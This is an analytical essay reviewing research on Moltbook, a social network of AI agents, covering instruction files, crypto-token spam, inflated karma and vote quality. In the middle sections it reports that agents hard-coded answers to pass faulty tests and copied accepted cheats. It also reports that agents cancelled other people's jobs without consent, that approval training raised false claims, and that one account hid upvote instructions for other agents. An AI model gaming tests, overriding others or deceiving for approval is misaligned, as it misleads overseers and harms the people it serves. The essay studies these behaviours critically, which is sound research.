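Their own examples do not fit this division. They count the redesign among the hard constraints because posting fell, but a line asking agents not to post without a reason is advice that an agent can ignore. The wording of the crypto rule was also just a sentence in a text file. If a written request counts as hard whenever behaviour changes and as soft whenever it doesn't, the conclusion is true by definition.

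Zerhoudi and colleagues' claim that upvoting was not a step in the heartbeat checklist until March also has problems. Glama's *Moltbook*, a developer's early-February summary of the checklist, lists "Explore, upvote, comment, follow" as one of the steps. Agents were already upvoting before the redesign, when 62.5% of posts had at least one upvote, compared with 60.9% afterwards. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, which is the main sign that the new wording had any effect on voting.

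Replying is an even clearer counterexample. The new checklist explicitly made it the top priority, but this had no measurable effect over four days. Agents took part in 12.7% of the discussions under their own posts, compared with 13.1% before. Zerhoudi and colleagues reasonably point out that four days may be too short to see a change.

A more useful distinction is between rules the server enforces and rules that only appear in the text. The March skill file on ClawHub describes several enforced rules. An agent that posts again within 30 minutes gets an error message showing how long to wait, and an automatic moderator deletes crypto posts from communities that have not chosen to allow them. Rules like these would work just as well on a script or a person as on a language model. When they reduce the number of posts, that is evidence about the server, because the agents may still be trying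 to post as often as before.

To find out whether agents follow instructions, researchers need changes to the instruction text that the server does not enforce. The redesign is the best such case in the archive, and its results are mixed. Moltbook could run a much better test by sending a new checklist to a random half of its agents. Even without randomizing, it could use its server logs, which would record when each agent first fetched a new file, to compare agents that had fetched it with those that had not yet.

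The instruction files still clearly have a large influence on whether agents turn up and what they do by default. Without the heartbeat entry, most agents would presumably never return to the site. The phrase "my human" seems to have spread from the skill file, and all of the example posts in the 41 archived copies are addressed to the general community, where most posts ended up. (Token posts made up 64.1% of that community's posts, but it would have had around 300,000 even without them.) It is much less certain how far changing the wording can shift the behaviour of agents already on the site.

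### How a reward can reach an agent

Calling karma a "reward" can be misleading. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that a training program uses to adjust a model's weights, the internal values that determine its output, so that whatever earned the reward becomes more likely. Upvotes don't change the weights of the model that receives them. They can affect behavior only through the text the model reads, the notes it keeps, the person who runs it, or the training of a later model.

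According to the March skill file, an agent begins each visit by requesting a summary page, which displays its karma and a list of suggested actions. One sample suggestion is to "read and respond to build karma." When an agent upvotes a post, the server's reply mentions that the author has gained a point. Because the agent sees its score next to advice on how to raise it, an agent that then answers its comments may be following the advice rather than pursuing the score. Upvotes and instructions are not really competing explanations in such a case, since the text around the score gives the model a reason to act on it.

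A vote can affect an agent beyond a single visit if the agent keeps notes. It might record that its post about debugging did well and read this the next time it decides what to write. Whether it does so depends on how its operator has set up its memory. The agent may also learn the wrong lesson from its note if the post did well by luck.

Operators can respond to karma even when their agents do not. An operator who sees that an agent is unpopular may rewrite its persona, switch it off, or replace it with a copy of a popular one. Moltbook as a whole would then shift towards whatever gets upvotes, even though no individual agent had adapted. But some operators give instructions that don't depend on karma. ChatBotKit, a service for building agents, shows an example agent whose standing prompt is to read the latest Moltbook instructions, vote and take part, and write a new post. An agent with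 that prompt has reason to post on every run, whether or not anyone upvoted its last post.

Training is the slowest way for upvotes to influence agents. A developer could train a new model on Moltbook posts, favouring those with high scores, which would make karma a reward in the technical sense. Meta owns both Moltbook and the Muse agent, so it would have the data to try this. The training would affect every agent that used the new model, including those that had never received an upvote.

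These differences can show how a reward changes an agent's behaviour. If hiding the score from the agent immediately changes its behaviour, the reward was acting through the context. If the behaviour continues until someone deletes the agent's notes, the reward was acting through memory. A change that coincides with an edit to the persona file suggests that the operator was responsible, and one that appears in thousands of unrelated agents on the day of a model release suggests that training was. The public record of posts and votes contains none of this information, which is a large part of why two careful teams could study the same site in the same month and disagree about whether votes matter.

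## What happens when posting pays or cheating is rewarded?

It is unclear whether upvotes make agents post more, but tokens almost certainly did. Token posts made up 57.2% of the posts Feng and colleagues collected, and 96% of those published on 9 February 2026. They came from mbc-20, a scheme that credited agents with cryptocurrency tokens for publishing a line of structured text.

### Tokens for posting

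Outside developers created mbc-20, modelling it on a scheme for recording tokens on the Bitcoin blockchain. Moltbook had no part in it. The developer floflo777, in *MBC-20*, describes commands for creating, claiming and transferring tokens. Earning them works as follows:

1. Someone creates a token by posting a "deploy" command, which sets its name, its total supply and the most that a single post can claim.
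2. An agent "mints", or claims, part of that supply by posting a second command. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* gives the example `{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`, which claims 100 CLAW tokens.
3. An indexer, a program running outside Moltbook, reads the posts and credits the tokens to the accounts that published them.
4. An operator can link an agent's account to a wallet on the Base blockchain, claim the tokens there and sell them.

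A minting post earns the same amount whether or not anyone reads it, so the only way to earn more is to post more. The supply is also limited, which gives everyone a reason to hurry. In floflo777's sample command, the token has a supply of 21 million and each post can claim 100, so it would take 210,000 posts to claim the full supply of that one token.

Moltbook limits how often each account can post, but an operator can have many accounts. An account posting every half hour could claim 4,800 tokens a day, and a hundred such accounts could claim 480,000. On the day the flood peaked, 73,750 accounts posted for the first time. This is consistent with operators adding accounts to mint tokens faster, although many of the accounts may have belonged to newcomers with one agent each.

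*Agents in the Wild* (2026) calls the minting coordinated manipulation, partly because the same CLAW command appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names. This repetition is weak evidence of coordination, because the scheme requires a fixed format, so two strangers claiming 100 CLAW would post identical text. Groups of similar account names are better evidence that some operators ran several accounts.

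Minting continued even though, in the same data, posts containing cryptocurrency keywords had an average score of 34.3, compared with 96.3 for other posts. Low scores would matter to someone trying to build karma, but nothing in floflo777's description suggests that the tokens depend on votes.

The flood of minting posts shows that people respond to money, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. An operator can add the minting skill to an agent with one command, according to ClawKit's directory listing *mbc-20*, and a script with no model could post the same line. Minting also does not seem to have spread much through the feed. By the counts in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, about 59,000 agents began with ordinary posts, and only around 2,600 of them, or 4%, later posted token commands. Many of the others posted only once or twice and so had little chance to switch,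 but the figure is still low for a site where minting was so common.

### Complaints and penalties

Some agents objected to the flood of minting posts. Feng and colleagues examined 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, 47 of which had received minting posts. They found 886 posts discussing the flood and classed 305 as complaints. Of these, 217 were direct and 88 were only implied, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". Thirty of the communities with complaints had received no minting posts. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents actively enforce norms, even across community boundaries.

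"Enforce" is too strong a word for these complaints. The dataset contains almost 600,000 minting posts, or about 2,000 for every complaint. Agents in unaffected communities may have been complaining about their own feeds, which can include posts from elsewhere on the site, rather than defending other communities. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 47 communities affected by the flood (45%) and 30 of the 113 others (27%). This difference may partly reflect size, since busy communities are more likely to attract both spam and complaints about it.

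Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found a similar pattern in replies to instructions. They searched 39,026 posts for words that might prompt an agent to act, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and found them in 18.4%. Replies to these posts were more likely to contain cautionary words such as "unsafe" or "risky" than replies to other posts. But this method cannot distinguish a warning from a reply that merely discusses the same subject. If a post explains how to secure a server, a friendly reply is quite likely to contain the word "unsafe". Manik and Wang also could not tell whether any agent had followed an instruction or heeded a warning.

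Zerhoudi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They found leaked passwords and instructions for cyberattacks left alone on the site, and they blame a lack of moderation and social norms. When they used a language model to classify how comments relate to what they answer, it labeled only 0.01% of the relations as conflicts.

These findings are compatible. Feng and colleagues counted separate posts about the flood, and a classifier of replies would miss those posts. More importantly, Moltbook had plenty of objections but hardly any sanctions, which differ from objections because they penalize the offender.

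An objection can itself punish a person, because most people dislike disapproval and may lose friends or customers over it. A minting account has little to lose from objections. Only 8.2% of token posts received any comment, and an account that only publishes a fixed line may never read the replies. Downvotes are scarce on Moltbook and would not have reduced a minting account's income.

The only way to penalize minters was to stop their tokens. The indexer could have refused to credit accounts that flooded unrelated communities, or Moltbook could have suspended them. Moltbook's February crypto filter was a step in this direction, but a minter still gets the tokens if the indexer reads a post before it is deleted. ClawHub's *Moltbook Spam Filter*, an add-on listed as removing 96% of minting spam from an agent's feed, helps readers but doesn't affect minters, who don't need readers to earn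 tokens.

### Copying an accepted cheat

A payment can change agents' behaviour even when they don't imitate each other, so researchers studying imitation need to control what each agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

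Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, a function might be meant to add two numbers, but a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct function would fail this test, while an agent could pass it by adding a line that returns 5 for those inputs. The instructions forbade such tricks and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

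Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and let them open a shared record of their teammates' submitted code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so in effect it accepted cheats and rejected correct solutions.

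In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, although the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68. The first-round cheating therefore came mostly from learning that passing the visible tests was enough, and had little to do with being in a team.

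Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams produced their own records and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too.

Vaid avoided this difficulty in another experiment by planting the cheats in the record. With no cheat in the record, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and with a single accepted one, 96% did. The same change took gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra started at 17% and reached 58%.

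The entry could have led agents to cheat in two ways. It showed that the check accepted cheating, which gave them permission, and it showed code that passed, which gave them a method. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also noted that an audit had overturned the acceptance, so permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated, which suggests that having a method matters too.

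Respect for a teammate seems to matter less. When Vaid presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it. When Vaid presented it as a teammate's, all 84 did. "Social contagion" may therefore be a slightly misleading name for an effect that mostly occurs when a worked example enters an agent's context.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours over several rounds. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents always submitted correct code, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the remaining agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared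 with 2% of those without one.

Influence may not explain the whole gap between 44% and 2%, because some problems could have encouraged cheating throughout a network. The cheating also didn't carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings worked well in some conditions. In the networks, when the honest agents posted that the test was faulty, cheating was at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In a smaller experiment, 20% of agents cheated after reading a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did after the same warning when the record had labelled the cheat "accepted". Objections can evidently influence agents that read them, but much less once the system has rewarded the conduct. On Moltbook, the indexer was already paying for the posts that other agents complained about.

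The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Group failures without a reward

Groups of agents can also do worse than single agents even when nobody rewards or demonstrates bad conduct. One task in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

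The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 to 5 points for the two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor predictor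 of how a team of its copies would do on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and coders often finished their own part without checking whether the whole program missed sick patients. The researchers estimated the single agent's average advantage across models at 24 points, which fell to 4 after they adjusted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

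The language model that searched the transcripts for these behaviours already had each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The experiments with different team structures are more convincing. Letting agents chat as a group or review each other's work did not reliably help. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, and having the manager write down the safety requirements, brought sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent.

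Moltbook's agents have different operators and no manager. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a closer equivalent, teams in which each agent serves a different person and all the agents share a limited resource. It compared these teams with a single coordinator acting for everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30%, even though they could message one another. Larger teams also had more idle members. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

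Agents on the GPT and Qwen models instead cancelled or shrank others' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the group's total can improve even when some members have good reason to complain.

Another setting involved group orders and bookings in which one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in roughly a third to a half of runs that agent checked out before reading the request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun unchanged. When only a lead agent could check out, 47% succeeded, so appointing a leader did almost nothing here, although it had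 helped with the computing budget.

These two studies suggest caution in blaming bad incentives or bad examples when field data show conduct getting worse as an agent network grows. The cause may also be that nobody is responsible for the result or that messages arrive too late.

### Training on approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when an audience's approval changes a model's weights, which neither the mbc-20 tokens nor Vaid's shared records did. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and posting about news stories.

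For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated audience members, played by another language model, commented on both and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to make the winning message more likely. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards they tested the model on new material and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table shows results for text feedback. "Gain" is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50 percentage points.

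| Task | Model | Gain | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| News posts | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| News posts | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but false claims increased in five of the six cases. El and Zou's most striking number, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% on news posts, or from about 17 false posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024 stories. The increases in false claims in sales messages are much smaller, at three or four extra messages each, and could easily be noise.

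Llama's news posts are an important exception. They became more popular and less often false, so winning approval does not always require deception. The effect of training presumably depends on what the audience likes and how the model wrote before training.

The paper's abstract also makes the trade-off look neater than it is. For sales, it pairs the gain from one training method with the rise in deception from the other. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

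Some evidence suggests that the gains extend beyond simulated audiences. When people compared product descriptions, they preferred the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This shows that the training made the model more persuasive to people, but not that they preferred the false claims.

Imitation, training and payment for volume need different remedies, because the effect of the reward persists in a different place in each case. Minting depended on tokens and operators' instructions. If the indexer stopped paying, operators would lose their reason to continue, but some agents might keep minting until somebody changed their settings.

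An accepted cheat made agents more likely to cheat again, mostly while it remained in their context. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents in Vaid's experiments cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Vaid suggests preventing the effect by accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

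A trained model keeps its habits in every new conversation, even if the audience that rewarded them is gone. Developers would have to retrain it to remove them. Imitated behavior could also become trained behavior if a developer trained the next model on records of agent teams, including accepted cheats. Vaid leaves open whether this would make the cheating permanent.

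## Does karma on an agent network measure quality?

High karma on Moltbook should indicate that an agent's posts are worth reading. Such a score is useful to strangers only if three conditions hold. Participants must keep one identity long enough to expect further dealings, so that good conduct now can benefit them later. The site must record feedback on their conduct and show it to others, and those others must use it when choosing whom to deal with. On eBay, for example, buyers have paid more to sellers with good ratings, which gives sellers a reason to protect their ratings.

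A score can meet all three conditions and still be a poor guide to quality, for instance if voters favor whatever is already popular. So it also matters whether better contributions get more votes.

### Few agents stay

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the 53,809 agents that acted at least five times between 27 January and 9 March. By the end of that period, 49,891 of them (92.7%) had stopped, meaning they had been silent for more than two days. The figure therefore probably includes some agents whose operators had switched them off for a weekend. But *The Lobster Tank*, an independent analysis of posts up to 20 February, also found short stays, with 64.5% of agents posting on only one day.

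An agent that leaves after a day gains nothing from a good reputation. Karma might still have been useful among the 3,918 agents that remained, if they had dealt with each other often enough for reputation to matter.

Agents probably didn't interact with each other repeatedly. Researchers measure repeat contact by reciprocity, the share of links between agents that run both ways. A link between two agents is mutual if each has replied to the other. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,151,825 links and 18,855 mutual pairs. Each pair contains two links, so reciprocity was 3.3%. Early estimates vary a lot. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), which covers the first three and a half days, reports the highest.

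| Source | Period covered (2026) | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz | to 31 January | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | to 8 February | about 1% |
| *The Lobster Tank* | to 20 February | 1.2% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | to 9 March | 3.3% |

Some of the difference comes from method. Holtz included replies to comments, while Price and colleagues could collect only comments made directly on posts, up to 100 per post. Even Holtz's figure is below the 30% to 60% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for human communities. They also cite 22% for Twitter, but that figure describes users who follow each other rather than users who reply to each other.

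Reputation can be useful even when reciprocity is low. A buyer who never meets the same seller twice can still benefit from other buyers' ratings. Agents that rarely meet again may even need a public score more, because they learn little about each other first-hand.

### Votes are scarce and almost never negative

Agents on Moltbook cast few votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments and 53.9% of posts had no upvotes. The 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes and posts received 19,340, compared with about 3.16 million upvotes. On Reddit, downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes. Downvotes remained rare as Moltbook matured. In data running to October, De Marzo and colleagues found that downvotes made up 0.31% of 13.5 million votes on posts.

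Spam explains some of the missing upvotes, since a comment that a script has pasted a thousand times doesn't deserve one. But it makes the shortage of downvotes harder to explain, because agents that were judging what they read would have had plenty to vote against.

Without downvotes, a post that 500 agents read and disliked can have the same score as one that nobody opened. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, argue that a rating system for agents must distinguish an unrated participant from an average one. Their system, Cairn, gives a newcomer a neutral score of 0.5 with zero confidence, and the confidence rises as ratings come in. Moltbook shows only the total. The median agent has a karma of 1, which could mean that others found it dull or that they never noticed it.

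Some upvotes also involve no judgement. In *williawa's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, an operator reports that his agent was willing to set up a background program that upvoted and answered posts automatically. In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth describe a more innocent case, in which their bot summarised the site's main themes and upvoted every post it cited as an example. One theme was rampant promotion of crypto tokens, so the bot would have upvoted the promotions it cited.

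### Impossible vote counts

In Moltbook's first weeks, the recorded votes were often wrong. docs.rs' *aidaemon 0.2.1*, the published files of an agent program, includes a copy of the site's top posts from early February. The first post on the list, an advertisement for a documentation tool, has 988,163 upvotes and 3 downvotes. For that count to be genuine, about two-thirds of the accounts then registered would have had to upvote the post, yet most accounts never posted or commented.

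The top ten posts in this copy have a total of 7.3 million upvotes. That is more than twice what Zerhoudi and colleagues later counted across 1.3 million posts, of which the most upvoted post had 7,858. Moltbook presumably corrected the counts or deleted the posts in the meantime.

Two other entries show how little these numbers meant. One has 505,828 upvotes and 297,703 downvotes, about 15 times as many downvotes as all the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data combined. Another has 317,295 upvotes, but its entire text is "@galnagli - responsible disclosure test". This is apparently the post that Wiz rewrote to prove that it could, so any real votes on it were for the original text.

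A flaw in the voting system could explain such totals. Spinner and Illingworth's bot found several Moltbook posts about a "race condition", a fault that depends on the timing of requests. A server should check whether an agent has already voted and refuse a second vote. But if an agent sends many requests at once, they may all pass the check before the server records the first vote, so all of them count.

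This makes the early vote data hard to use. For example, the average scores that *Agents in the Wild* reported for crypto posts and other posts imply a total score of about 8.5 million across 137,485 posts, again far more than the later count for the whole site. The difference between the two averages may therefore mostly reflect which posts had faulty counts.

### Who holds the karma

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts. The top five together held 551,000 points and had written an average of ten posts each. *The Lobster Tank* appears to identify them, since the five accounts at the top of its list have 551,120 points in total:

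| Account | Karma | Upvotes on its posts |
|---|---|---|
| agent_smith | 235,871 | 53 |
| chandog | 110,119 | 184 |
| donaldtrump | 104,495 | 0 |
| crabkarmabot | 54,886 | 72 |
| KingMolt | 45,749 | 187 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that somebody allocated this karma from outside, while *The Lobster Tank* attributes it to the voting flaw. Neither traces the points to their source. Some could have come from upvotes on comments, since donaldtrump wrote 4,267 comments. But agent_smith was one of 39 accounts with nearly the same name, which makes an innocent explanation unlikely.

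Karma was more accurate for some other well-known agents, roughly matching the upvotes on their posts as intended. eudaemon_0 had 8,308 karma and 8,022 upvotes, and the three other agents that *The Lobster Tank* lists as legitimate had similarly close totals. The leaderboard was still useless for finding these agents because the manufactured scores were so much larger.

Karma is also very concentrated. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.966 in their text and 0.935 in their figure and summary. If a small group shared all the karma equally and everyone else had none, that group would be 3.4% of agents at the first value and 6.5% at the second. The discrepancy makes little practical difference. A high Gini coefficient does not show that karma is a bad measure, since a few agents might really be much better than the rest.

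The manufactured accounts also distort the correlations. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that karma had a correlation of 0.050 with the number of posts and comments an agent had written, and of 0.001 with its number of followers. The usual correlation coefficient depends on squared distances from the average, which was 29 for karma, so agent_smith has about 5.6 million times the weight of an agent 100 points above the average. The near-zero results may therefore be very weak evidence about ordinary agents.

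In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers in a sample of 3,050 posts. They take this as evidence that karma indicates trust and that agents choose to follow others with a good record. But agents whose posts appear high in the feed would collect both votes and followers even if nobody trusted them. The study also doesn't show whether the karma or the followers came first.

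### How ranking brings votes

Karma correlates with attention. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, an author's karma is the best single predictor of whether a post gets any response. Agents with more than 1,000 karma got a response to 95.8% of their posts, compared with 54.2% for all posts.

This could mean that agents use karma to decide what to read, as a working reputation system requires, but there are simpler explanations. Karma is the sum of past votes, so an agent whose posts attract votes will have high karma whether or not anybody looks at it. De Marzo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.48 between a post's upvotes and its author's karma, but some of that is automatic, because the author's karma includes the votes on that post. Agents with negative karma are a better test. If readers used karma to decide whom to avoid, these agents should get few comments, yet they averaged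 63 per post, well above the site average.

Another explanation is that the feed can rank posts by score. A post with more votes appears higher, where more agents see it and some vote for it, which keeps it there.

Suppose two equally good posts, A and B, appear at the same time, and A happens to get the first vote. Each hour 100 agents visit, of whom 80 read the post at the top of the feed and 20 read the one below it. One in every 20 readers upvotes the post they read, so A gains four votes an hour and B gains one. After five hours A has 21 votes and B has 5.

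If B were twice as good, one in ten of its readers would upvote it. It would gain two votes an hour and have 10 after five hours, still less than half of A's total. Judging by karma, A's author would seem to be the better writer. Since A has four times as many readers, B would have to be more than four times as appealing to catch up.

This probably happens on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect such a loop because the number of comments was the only feature they tested that clearly correlated with upvotes (0.317). But good posts would attract both comments and votes without any loop. Price and colleagues found that accounts that joined early had collected far more upvotes, which could reflect a loop or just the extra time they had. The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues is better evidence that agents are susceptible, because the researchers controlled which recommendation counts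 the agents saw.

An agent called SelfOrigin seemed to demonstrate the loop on purpose by posting that "this post will get a lot of upvotes" and would reach first place in the general community. Spinner and Illingworth report that the post reached the top of the leaderboard with 26,729 upvotes and 124 downvotes. They think it worked because agents respond to confident claims.

The post had no useful content, so the votes cannot have been a reward for it, but it is unclear how many agents the post persuaded. The vote count is higher than the 22,020 agents that Li found had posted or commented by 5 February, and the voting flaw was known by then. Asking for votes didn't reliably work. *The Lobster Tank* describes an account that published nearly 1,900 posts with a hidden instruction for other agents to upvote them. These posts averaged 0.2 upvotes, compared with 3.8 for the whole site.

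### Do better contributions get more votes?

To test whether votes reflect quality, Zerhoudi and colleagues correlated upvotes with features of posts that a computer can easily count. The correlation was 0.063 for word count and 0.018 for whether the post contained a link. They concluded that votes carry no signal of quality.

*The Lobster Tank* also used length but concluded the opposite. Posts under 50 characters averaged 1.5 upvotes and posts over 2,000 characters averaged 6.9, which it took to mean that the site rewards substance. Both results can be true. When a few posts get thousands of votes and most get none, the average can rise with length even though length explains very little of the variation, about 0.4% for a correlation of 0.063. The shortest posts also include token-minting commands, which few agents had reason to upvote, so the rising average may partly reflect ordinary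 posts doing better than those commands.

Length and links are weak measures of quality, especially on a network of AI agents. A person who writes 500 words has usually made some effort, but a language model can produce 500 words of padding as easily as analysis. A link may lead to a source or to a scam, and over 80% of the links on Moltbook pointed to the site's own infrastructure. Votes could therefore track quality very well even if they ignored both length and links.

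Chard and colleagues ran a better test, in which a language model read about three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters and scored them from 0 to 1 against written criteria. About 73% of agents averaged above 0.65, and 10% averaged below 0.35. The low-scoring comments were mostly low-effort or self-promoting rather than malicious. They usually stayed on topic but were poorly reasoned.

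These scores had almost no correlation with an agent's upvotes (0.03) or karma (0.02). Extreme accounts cannot explain this, because the median karma was 117 in the low-scoring group and 116 in the high-scoring group.

Three comments are a small sample of an agent's work, and noisy scores weaken any measured correlation. But even if only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between agents, a measured correlation of 0.03 would imply a true one of about 0.06, which is still too weak to make karma a useful measure of quality.

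The more serious limitation is that the model scored only comments. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, posts received almost four times as many upvotes as comments, so karma comes mainly from posts. An agent might write careful posts and careless comments. The result also depends on how the model judges quality. A second model's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the first's, but two language models may share the same biases. Still, this is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that a stranger can't use karma to predict how well an agent will answer.

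### Why human-like patterns don't settle it

Moltbook resembles human sites in several ways, though this may not mean that its votes work like human votes. Using the largest dataset, with nearly 4.2 million posts, De Marzo and colleagues found that most posts get little attention while a few get an enormous amount, as on Reddit. They also found that the growth of discussions slows roughly in proportion to a post's age, much as on Twitter. Holtz found that a short chain of replies, averaging 2.91 steps, connects almost any two agents, as is typical of human social networks.

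None of this shows that votes go to good posts. If someone randomly shuffled the scores among all the posts on Moltbook, the distribution would be exactly the same, with a few huge scores and most near zero, but any connection with quality would be gone.

Copying alone can concentrate many agents on a few pages. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied how AI agents on a small public wiki chose which page to write on. The agents could see a list of recent edits, and a page that took up a fifth of the list drew about a fifth of the choices. The number of agents that had already written on a page mattered much less. The researchers then simulated agents that had no information about what the pages contained. These agents started a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked one of the last 100 edits at random and wrote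 on that page. At least 20 agents wrote on 2.8% of the simulated pages, compared with 3.1% of pages on the real wiki.

Short chains of replies are no better as evidence. Holtz points out that they appear in many networks that are not social, because a few long-range links are enough to connect everything. The conversations he studied looked much less human up close, and 93.5% of comments got no reply.

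Upvotes also rise more slowly with comments on Moltbook than on Reddit. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, De Marzo and colleagues found that average upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power of 0.79, so a post with ten times as many comments has only about 6.2 times as many upvotes on average. A general reluctance to upvote could not explain this, because it would reduce votes by the same proportion in small and large discussions.

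They tested four explanations: that large discussions attract more downvotes, that votes depend on the author's standing, that votes stop arriving before comments do, and that large discussions are more argumentative. They found that none of these fully explained the effect, and they leave its cause open.

Scripts that comment but never vote could also explain this, if they gather on busy posts and add comments there without adding upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues removed posts flooded with spam, but only where fewer than half of the comments were unique or fewer than a fifth came from different authors. A discussion in which 40% of comments were copies could have remained in the data. Whatever the cause, a long discussion is a weaker sign of approval on Moltbook than on Reddit.

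### Did the site get better?

Some observers think Moltbook improved after the crowds left. *The Lobster Tank* compares posts up to 5 February with posts from the following two weeks. The share of unique posts rose from 79% to 98%, average length rose by 37%, and average upvotes rose from 2.5 to 6.5. *The Lobster Tank* attributes these changes to spammers leaving while writers stayed.

But this analysis seems to have missed most of the spam. It includes 57,051 posts from 6 to 20 February, less than a sixth of the number of token posts that Feng and colleagues counted on 9 February alone. Including those repetitive posts would have made the second period look much worse. If the program that collected the data read a feed sorted by popularity, that would also explain why the later posts had more votes. The figures may fairly describe what an agent saw near the top of the feed, but not the site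 as a whole.

Votes per post seem to have risen somewhat over the longer term. Posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' dataset averaged 2.4 upvotes up to 9 March. De Marzo and colleagues counted 13.5 million votes on about 4.16 million posts up to October. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives roughly 3.6 votes for each later post, although the two datasets don't match exactly. The number of active agents fell by more than 90% over the same period, so the remaining agents must have voted more often. The rise doesn't show that they voted more carefully, and a smaller share of minting posts would raise the average by itself.

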